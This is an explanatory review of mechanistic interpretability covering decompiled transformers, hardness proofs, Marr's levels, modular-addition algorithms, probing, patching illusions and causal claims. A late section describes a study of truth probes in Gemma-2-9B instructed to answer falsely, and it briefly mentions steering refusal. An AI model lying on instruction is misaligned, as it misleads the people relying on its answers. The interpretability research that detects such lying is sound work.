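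The four-line program is less transparent than it looks, because f is still a small neural network that no library operation could replace. The rule about shares is an interpretation of how f behaves on samples. For some other tasks, the whole program consists of library operations. In a model that copies a list of unique numbers, the program records which number came before each position, finds the position whose predecessor is the number just written, and writes the number at that position. After copying 23 from the list 14, 23, 6, 9, it finds the 6, which follows 23. Attention heads that follow the same pattern also occur in larger language models, where they are called induction heads.

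### Which models could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected a model to have a short program only if the model still worked on the longer inputs. The table covers the best model for each task.

| Tasks | Number | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, model generalised to longer inputs | 8 | 8 |
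| Algorithmic, model did not generalise | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, model generalised | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages, model did not generalise | 3 | 0 |

The link between whether a model generalises and whether it can be decompiled is strong but imperfect. When Huang and colleagues retrained models from ten random starting points, all ten models for one copying task generalised, but they could decompile only seven. For another task, which interleaves three majority votes, they decompiled two models although none of the ten generalised.

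Huang and colleagues think their method's failures on models that do not generalise reveal something about those models, some of which may rely on heuristics. That may be right, but the method also failed on some models that do generalise, which is a reason for caution. It worked for brackets nested two, four and twelve deep but failed for three deep, because that model needed its layer normalisation. The three-deep task is unlikely to be the only one without a short program, so this failure probably reflects a limit of the method. Huang and colleagues accept that a model could contain a short program that their method misses.

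They also examined six models that were nearly perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens and poor on longer ones. When the program had to match the model only on the shorter inputs, three passed the layer-normalisation test and three still failed. So a model can do a task almost perfectly over some range of input lengths without containing a program that this method can extract.

The successes partly answer the worry about missing source code, because some of these networks contain a program that people can read, even though nobody wrote it. The one-layer and four-layer models with translations of 56 and 16 million lines both learned to find the most frequent token in a string, and both reduced to equivalent three-line programs. Among ten one-layer models trained on this task from different starting points, pruning left seven different patterns of connections but only one program, so the same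 algorithm can occupy different parts of a network.

These were small models trained on tasks that researchers already suspected short programs could solve. Huang and colleagues think an entire language model is unlikely to amount to a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied. They find it plausible that language models contain such programs for particular subtasks, but leave testing this to future work.

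### Proofs that reverse engineering is hard

Several mathematical results suggest that no method could work on every network, although each result depends on what the method is required to produce.

Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, start from the idea that understanding a system means being able to fix it. By their definition, someone has reverse engineered a system if they can produce a compact procedure that takes a desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of interventions that achieves it. For example, if we want the XOR network to output 1 whenever at least one input is 1, halving the output of B is enough, because the result for (1, 1) becomes 2 − 2 × ½ = 1. Storing a complete simulation of the network or replacing the network would not count as understanding.

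They prove that no algorithm can do this for every system in a broad class. Such an algorithm could find the smallest change that would make a given system accept at least one input. If no change is needed, the system already accepts some input; otherwise, it accepts none. The algorithm could therefore determine whether any given program accepts at least one input. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that this is impossible for any question about a program's behaviour whose answer is "yes" for some programs and "no" for others.

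The proof requires systems whose parts can hold infinitely many values. Gurushankar and Grover note that the problem becomes decidable when the number of values is finite, as in a real computer. In principle one could then try every possibility, but this brings back the curse of dimensionality. They also see no natural reason to look for the smallest intervention in an artificial network, where changing many parts is easy. Their definition suits the brain better, since intervening at each site may require surgery. Rice's theorem also applies to ordinary software, yet engineers still reverse engineer particular programs.

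Other results concern problems that are solvable in principle but may take too long to solve in practice. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) showed that finding the neurons a behaviour depends on is extremely hard in circuits with feedback loops. Predicting whether an output neuron will ever fire is equally hard. The result does not apply to a single pass through a feedforward network, which a computer can simulate quickly.

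Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied the search for a feedforward network's smallest sufficient circuit, the smallest set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the others are removed. In the XOR network, A suffices without B on the input (1, 0), but both are needed to cover all four inputs. The problem is NP-hard even for one input, so a fast general method is again unlikely.

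The proof converts a puzzle known to be hard into a neural network. The puzzle is to determine whether a group of people includes k who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues build a four-layer network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. This network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when the group includes k such people. For k = 3, the circuit has three neurons for the pairs, three for the people and the two extra neurons, or eight in all. A fast way of finding smallest circuits would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

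*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) later extended the analysis to many other questions about circuits. Requiring a circuit to work on all inputs puts the problem in a class thought to be even harder. Keeping the network shallow or accepting a nearly smallest circuit does not make the problem easy. It is easier to find any sufficient circuit together with one neuron whose removal breaks it, by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes and then putting the last one back. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons, which could explain why automatic searches often return circuits larger than they need to be.

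The usual reply is that these are worst-case results. A network built to encode a puzzle about acquaintances may look nothing like a trained one, and trained networks might have some structure that makes them easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing search methods often give unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. They also suggest a practical approach to the single-input version, which is to convert it into a logic problem (SAT) that existing solvers handle fairly well.

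Huang and colleagues' work gives the optimistic reply some support. By pruning translations of up to 16 million lines, they found short programs inside them, at least in models that generalise to longer inputs. This did not solve the problem that Adolfi and colleagues proved hard, because nobody showed that the programs were the shortest possible, and the programs had to match only 90% of outputs. A researcher who wants a readable program may not need the shortest one. But if the search fails, the researcher does not know whether the network contains no short program or the method missed it.

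## Levels of analysis: the task, the algorithm and its implementation

Huang and colleagues found a single program behind seven different patterns of connections, so describing a network's program is not the same as describing its connections. The neuroscientist David Marr made a similar distinction for brains and computers. In 1982 he proposed that a full understanding of any system that processes information has three levels:

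- Computational: which function the system computes, and why that function suits the task.
- Algorithmic: how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and by what steps it gets from one to the other.
- Implementational: which physical parts carry out those steps.

Marr's example was a supermarket till, which computes sums because of what shoppers expect of a bill. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* lists the four rules he used: zero (buying nothing extra adds nothing to the bill), commutativity (the order of the goods doesn't matter), associativity (paying for the goods in two piles doesn't change the total) and inverses (a refund cancels a purchase). Addition modulo 113, in which 113 counts as 0, also obeys all four, even though a till that used it would charge nothing for goods worth exactly 113 dollars. The rules therefore don't quite single out ordinary addition,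 although Marr thought they did.

The computational level covers both what a system does and why, though people often shorten it to "what the system does". *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2022) argues that the "why" has its own explanatory role of showing that the computed function is appropriate for the task. At the algorithmic level, a till might add using decimal digits and carry from right to left. A child with a pencil can follow the same algorithm with a very different implementation.

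Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, used four levels, separating the mechanisms an algorithm relies on from the hardware that realises them. This division fits neural networks rather well, with attention heads and ReLU neurons as the mechanisms and computer chips as the hardware. Interpretability researchers who discuss implementation nearly always mean the heads and neurons, since the same network can run on many kinds of chip.

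### Levels of mechanisms

Philosophers who study mechanisms also talk about levels, but they mean parts nested inside parts. In *Levels* (2015), Craver recommends asking, for any use of the word, what is being ranked, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items on the same level. In his levels of mechanisms, the items are working parts, and each part is one level below the mechanism it helps make up. For example, neuron B is a part of the XOR network, and the multiplication of x₁ by its weight is a part of what happens in neuron B. Craver gives no general rule for when two things share a level, so these levels apply within one mechanism and do not rank everything in nature on a single scale.

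Marr's levels are different descriptions of the same system. Unlike a gear, the rule for carrying digits is not one of a cash register's parts. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) likewise distinguish Marr's levels from levels of organisation, which rank a whole above its parts.

The two schemes can be combined, because Marr's questions apply to a part as well as to a whole. Neuron B computes whether both inputs are 1, which suits its task because A is too large in exactly that case. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies all three of Marr's levels to a program that learns to play video games, and then to the program's image-processing component.

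### A network that adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by 113, much as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

At the computational level, the function is known because the researchers chose it, but why the network came to compute it is less obvious. Training used only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, which the network could memorise, and at first it did. It answered the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Training also included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, and without this or some similar pressure the networks never improved in this way. Nanda and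 colleagues think the network switched to addition because it gets the training pairs right with smaller parameters than memorising does. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later theory of grokking as a competition between two such solutions predicted two further effects, which experiments confirmed.

The algorithm that they proposed treats numbers as angles. This suits the task because adding 113 leaves a remainder unchanged, just as adding a full turn leaves an angle unchanged. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The steps are:

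1. Represent a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b as cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Give each possible answer c the score
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
4. Add up the scores for several frequencies and choose the c with the highest total.

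The same steps work modulo 5, where k = 1 makes each number worth 72°. To add 3 and 4, start with angles of 216° and 288°. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81 and a sine of 0.59, which is an angle of 144°, the position of the number 2. The scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
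| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A second frequency widens the gap between the right answer and the others. This matters much more modulo 113, because with one frequency the closest wrong answer scores 0.998.

At the implementation level, step 1 takes place in the embedding matrix, the table of parameters that turns each number into 128 activations. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, to this matrix and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong. The rest of the network used five of them. The attention heads and neurons carry out step 2. Steps 3 and 4 take place in the output weights, which consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Each pattern takes its input from one direction in the neurons' activations. The formulas in step 2 explained 93% to 98% of the variance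 in the activations along these directions (100% would be a perfect fit).

Ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the error, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network do worse than guessing.

The evidence was weakest for step 2, which requires multiplication. A formula containing products of sines and cosines fitted the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons well, but a good fit doesn't show how the network produces those activations. Later work revised this part of the account.

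### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether every network that learns the task uses this algorithm, which they called the clock. They compared two transformers trained to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention weights, so its heads could not help with multiplication. They proposed a new algorithm, the pizza, for the second network.

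The pizza algorithm also places a and b on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. In the modulo 5 example, the midpoint of 3 and 4 lies in the direction of 252°. Doubling this gives 504°, which is 144° after subtracting a full turn, so the answer is again 2. A network can double an angle t without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

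The weakness of this method is that two points on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint near the centre, where its direction is hard to read. The pizza's scores therefore contain an extra factor:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Three pairs that add up to 2 modulo 5 show the effect on the score of the correct answer when k = 1:

| Pair | Clock | Pizza |
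|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 4 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0, 2 | 1 | 0.31 |

Both networks answered every sum correctly, so Zhong and colleagues could not tell from the answers which algorithm each used. They first compared the gradients of a score with respect to the two inputs. The pizza only adds its inputs, so a small change to either should affect the score in the same way, whereas in the clock the effect of one input depends on the other. The similarity of the two gradients was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the network with ordinary attention. A second test measured how much the correct answer's score varied among pairs with the same difference a − b, as a share of its overall variation. This share should be low for the pizza, and it was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. Finally, when they reduced the constant-attention network to a single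 circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula 75%.

They then trained networks with attention between constant and ordinary, and saw a sharp switch from one pattern to the other. They concluded that a task can have several algorithms and that small design choices determine which one a network learns. But both algorithms require numbers arranged in circles, and only 34% of their one-layer transformers had such an arrangement. They left most of the others unexplained.

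### How later work revised the story

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that in both types of transformer, the best description of the first layer of neurons before ReLU is a sum of two waves, one for each input, rather than the products that Nanda and colleagues had fitted.

They argued that clock and pizza are two implementations of a single, more abstract algorithm that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus can't be split into smaller factors like this, so the networks use an approximate version. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and only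 the right answer fits well at every frequency. The theory does more than group the two older algorithms under a looser name, because it predicts that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, which the experiments confirmed.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and concluded that the clock algorithm does not arise in practice. They examined groups of neurons that shared a frequency, using the two original networks of Zhong and colleagues. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the filled disc expected from the pizza algorithm. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

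This is good evidence against two wholly separate algorithms, but the networks still differ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues rate the difference between the two types on the gradient test as very strong. They also found some neurons in the ordinary-attention networks that respond to a + b in the way that multiplication would produce. Those networks seem to use mostly the pizza algorithm, with a little of the clock algorithm.

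*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that the input weights of simple ReLU networks form nearly square waves, which jump between two values, rather than smooth ones. Some networks were trained with so many wrong labels that they scored 0.4%, but idealised networks built from the positions of their waves scored 95.8%. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. A more cautious reading is that the trained networks already contained much of the necessary information, since the researchers supplied the rest of the idealised networks.

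*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces each neuron's frequency to its random starting values. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) accepts that these periodic features matter for generalisation but notes that earlier work had not fully explained why training finds them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and trigonometric identities beyond transformers and simple networks, in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

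### When two networks share an algorithm

Whether clock and pizza count as one algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe the problem with including every detail. Any network trivially has an algorithm, which is its forward pass, the sequence of calculations from input to output. Its representations are then just the lists of activations. For the network above, the algorithm would be "look up two lists of 128 numbers, mix them, multiply by these parameters, apply ReLU, multiply again and choose the largest result". This is true, but the same description, with different numbers filled in, would fit a network with random parameters.

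An informative account has to interpret the activations, for example by identifying one direction as representing cos(w(a + b)). Davies and Khakzar use "semantic interpretation" for finding out what activations represent, and "algorithmic interpretation" for finding out what the network does with these representations. Algorithmic interpretation depends on semantic interpretation.

If the forward pass were the algorithm, hardly any two networks would share one. At the other extreme, if the algorithm were just the function from inputs to outputs, all networks that add correctly would share one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a definition for the cases in between. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The definition still requires a choice of how much detail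 to include, and they argue that a notion of sameness without such a choice breaks down. (The formal test of whether a network implements an algorithm, causal abstraction, also needs a choice of variables.)

Their practical test can be run without knowing the algorithms. It makes altered copies of each network by changing only components that do not affect the behaviour, then measures how well a linear formula predicts one network's activations from another's. The pair scores near 1 if a network is no closer to its own copies than to the other network, and 0 if it is always closer to its own copies.

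Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, detecting whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. These results suggest that sharing an algorithm can be a matter of degree, which also seems the best way to think about the clock and pizza algorithms.

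They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Pairs of models scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average within the two families but only 0.13 across them, in line with earlier studies that had found different circuits. This evidence is weaker than the test with known algorithms, because models in one family also share training data and a design, which could themselves make the activations similar.

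### Where to start

Marr thought that we cannot explain perception by studying only neurons, just as we cannot explain flight by studying only feathers. To explain flight, we first have to understand aerodynamics. A 2024 paper by He, Achterberg and colleagues applies this view to neural networks, using the worm *C. elegans* as an example. Biologists have mapped all its neurons and their connections, but the map alone did not explain how the worm behaves. Similarly, researchers who want to find a circuit for deception in a language model first need to decide what counts as lying for such a system. In the modular-addition network, knowing the task gave researchers a reason to look for waves in the weights.

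The case for starting with the parts is that researchers can only test algorithms they have thought of. Nobody had described the pizza algorithm before Zhong and colleagues noticed that one network's gradients and scores did not fit the clock algorithm. Sun and Toneva point out that for most of what language models do, it is unclear how to write down even one plausible algorithm. But if researchers start with the parts, a search for the components behind next-word prediction may return the whole model.

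He and colleagues recommend using findings at each level to narrow the options at the others, and investigating further when levels conflict. Research on modular addition supports this advice. In one network, attention was constant and so could not perform the multiplication that the clock algorithm requires, which counted against the clock there. If the network used the pizza algorithm instead, its scores should fall when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, and they did. Two years later, a closer look at the neurons cast doubt on the clock even in the network that had seemed to fit it.

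## Information that is present and information that is used

Any claim about a network's algorithm includes claims about what its activations represent, for example that one direction stands for cos(w(a + b)). Researchers often look for representations by training a probe to predict a property of the input from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

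### Training a probe

To probe a language model for parts of speech, a researcher runs it on sentences whose words have labels such as "noun" and "verb", and records the activations h at each word. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The researcher then fits a classifier, most simply a linear one:

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

W and b are the probe's parameters, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W and b until the right labels get high probability, and the researcher then measures accuracy on examples kept out of training.

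Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, connects this accuracy to the mutual information between a property Z and the activations:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations h are known. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h), so a small loss guarantees that the activations carry a lot of information about Z.

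A probe's failure proves less than its success, because the information may still be present. A linear probe on the two inputs of the XOR network cannot compute whether exactly one of them is 1, although the inputs determine the answer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how complex a probe must be to do so.

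Suppose a network copies its inputs into a hidden state h = (x₁, x₂) and outputs h₁. A probe with weights (0, 1) recovers x₂ perfectly, but changing h₂ never affects the output. Trained networks can also contain unused information, such as what *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes as leftovers from earlier processing. If x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout the probe's training data, a probe for x₁ can put all its weight on h₂. It will then predict x₁ accurately on that data, and the network does use x₁, but the probe will be reading it from a component the network doesn't use.

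### Controls from 2019 and 2020

A powerful probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, the same number as there are real part-of-speech tags. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

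A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

Selectivity doesn't show whether a model uses the information, however. The probe for x₂ above is about as simple as a probe can be. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. In one control dataset, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. Probes still recovered tense from one model trained on this data with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the same design was trained on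 an ordinary sample of equal size. Much of the information came from the word vectors that the models started with. In a further experiment, random starting vectors reduced probe accuracy for this design from 82% to 61%, which is still better than guessing.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information from a trained model instead. They trained a linear probe on the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT correctly predicted about 94% of words visible in its input.

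| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT evidently relied on parts of speech at this point but not on phrase starts, even though a probe could easily find phrase starts. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could find a property and how much BERT relied on it.

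The last row is weak evidence, because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 directions and random deletion did nearly as much damage. The result for phrase starts is also limited, because earlier layers may already have used the information, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, and the method deletes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words BERT had to predict, deleting phrase-start information lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%.

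### Mismatches in recent models

By 2026 hardly anyone disputes the distinction, and newer work documents how often a model can contain information without using it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model chose the wrong answer from several candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer in 74% of these trials, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

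A model can also use information that probes recover only roughly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in simple images. The model divides each image into patches and gathers information for its answer in an extra position, the class token. In the middle layers, probes could recover the total count only roughly from patches containing a shape, but replacing the activations of one such patch could change the answer from 1 to 2. In the last layers, probes recovered the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but replacing their activations no longer affected the answer.

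A probe can detect a property other than the one it is named for. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may instead recognise individual words, because most words usually belong to one category. The paper proposes also reconstructing the activations from several candidate properties and comparing what each contributes.

### What it takes to represent something

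Harding draws on the philosophy of cognitive science for three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

In the copying network, h₂ meets the first condition but fails the second, while h₁ meets all three. If a fault sets h₁ to 0 when x₁ is 1, the network gives the wrong output, and restoring h₁ corrects it.

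Harding turns the second and third conditions into experiments on real models. To test for use, a researcher reduces the information that plausible probes can extract about one property, leaves what they can extract about other properties roughly unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. If a model is choosing between "is" and "are", erasing the information about whether the subject is singular should make the two about equally likely. A shift from "is" to "was" would suggest that the experiment had disturbed something else.

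To test whether a model misrepresents something, a researcher can correct the supposed error. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and the researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until probes classify the word as a noun. If the suspicion is right, BERT should then rate the sentence as more grammatical.

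*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third condition, misrepresentation, arguing that representing or misrepresenting something does not by itself explain success or failure. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. The third condition is still useful for explaining a model's mistakes, because information alone gives no basis for saying that an internal state is wrong.

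The experiments are difficult because the same activations can carry information about many properties. Locating the activations (the vehicle) therefore doesn't establish which property they stand for (the content). *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, so this information alone isn't enough to determine which of them the cell represents.

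### A hard case: truth, or the answer "True"?

Suppose a model has to answer "True" or "False", and a probe finds a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The direction could carry either of two contents:

| Statement | Instruction | "The statement is true" | "The answer to give is 'True'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Be honest | Yes | Yes |
| False | Be honest | No | No |
| True | Lie | Yes | No |
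| False | Lie | No | Yes |

If the model answers correctly, honest prompts cannot tell the two contents apart.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B, a language model they had instructed to answer wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned list. They ranked the directions by how closely each matched the probe, and then by how sensitive Gemma's answer was to each. Only two directions were in the top 16 of both rankings.

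Removing directions that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for directions that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. Ranking directions on half the statements and testing on the other half narrowed the gap to 12% against 8.5%. So Gemma uses part of what the probe detects, but the probe's weights don't reliably show which part.

That supports the view that Gemma uses the shared directions, but it doesn't show what they represent. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. If the directions represented "the statement is true" and Gemma reversed them to lie, removing them should have produced more "True" answers. The result fits better with the directions representing "the answer to give is 'True'". This is not conclusive, because Gemma followed the instruction to lie only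 loosely and still answered 40% of the statements correctly.

The third condition cannot settle the matter either. A strong signal on a false statement is a mistake if the content is "the statement is true", but correct if the content is the answer and the model is supposed to lie. We need to know the content before we can say whether the model has misrepresented anything. A better experiment is to hold the statement fixed, vary the instruction, and see which column of the table the vehicle follows.

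### Causal relevance and causal role

An intervention can show that a component matters to a behaviour (causal relevance) without showing what the component does (causal role). Suppose a network outputs h₁ × h₂, where h₁ = x₁ and h₂ is always 1. Setting h₂ to zero makes every output zero, so h₂ is causally relevant. But h₂ carries no information about the input, because it has the same value on every input. An interchange intervention reveals this, since replacing h₂ with its value from another input doesn't change the output.

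Interchange interventions can also mislead. Huang and Chang replaced one patch's activation with one from another image, and the answer rose from 1 to 2, as it would if the patch carried the other image's total count. But when the other image contained four shapes, the same kind of replacement raised the answer only to 2, so the patch affects the count but does not simply carry the total. Finding no effect can mislead too, because other components sometimes compensate for an ablated one.

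### The interpretability illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a more surprising problem. Researchers often patch one direction instead of a whole component, and a direction can produce exactly the expected change even if the network does not normally use it. Their smallest example has three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

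The output always equals x, which normally reaches it through h₃. The first neuron varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second neuron is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if something activated it.

Take the input x = 1, so that h = (1, 0, 1), and patch in information from the input 5, where h = (5, 0, 5). Patching along a direction v of length 1 adds the difference between the two states along v:

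h_new = h + ((h_source − h) · v) v

For v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the difference is 4/√2, and the new state is (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced h₃. The disconnected neuron supplied the information about the input, and the patch moved that information into the dormant neuron, which passed it to the output.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that some attention heads signal which name is repeated, and that later heads use this signal. An automatic search found a direction in a layer of neurons between them. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average, although replacing the whole layer's activations did not reduce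 it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the layer's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, had an effect of 141%, and still 128% after the same step. An effect above 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that the test would classify even h₃ as illusory. In the example above, patching along h₃ gives 5, but they calculated that patching along only the connected part of that direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8. They got 1.8 because they did not rescale that part to length 1, as the patching formula requires. With rescaling, the result is 5. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the supposedly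 illusory direction, because a network with a single output number has only one connected direction. The small network therefore cannot show whether the test works.

Their more general objection is stronger. Networks spread information over many neurons, and there may be more than one correct way to divide it up. Makelov and colleagues concede that a change of coordinates in the small network would make the illusory direction the faithful one, but they add that in GPT-2 this would mean mixing different components. We also can't dismiss the patch just because it creates an abnormal state, since patching h₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either.

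The two groups also read the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues count how often a patch changes the predicted name as intended, which was 4% of the time for the neuron layer and 70% for the residual stream. They take the 4% to mean that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a job, so a shift in preference can matter even if the prediction stays the same. Both groups agree that the residual stream carries the signal. Whatever we call the neuron-layer result, it shows that the expected change in behaviour is not enough to locate the information a model normally uses.

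### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place these problems in a hierarchy that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for causal questions. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations go together with refusal? | A probe can predict refusal from this layer |
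| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Changing them has this effect under the conditions tested |
| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this prompt, which it answered? | The change would have worked in this one case |

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. A probe might predict refusal because an earlier layer encodes something else that influences both the activations and the refusal. Adding a direction to the activations may reliably make a model refuse. This gives researchers a way to control refusal, but it does not show that the model normally uses a "refusal" variable to determine whether to refuse.

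Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could interpret about half of them as claiming more than the evidence supported. They call these potential gaps because a word such as "encodes" may just be conventional usage in the field. They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for simple cases, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one specified activation changed. It is much harder to say what would have happened if the model had not represented a request as harmful, because the researcher must first know which change in the activations would remove that representation.

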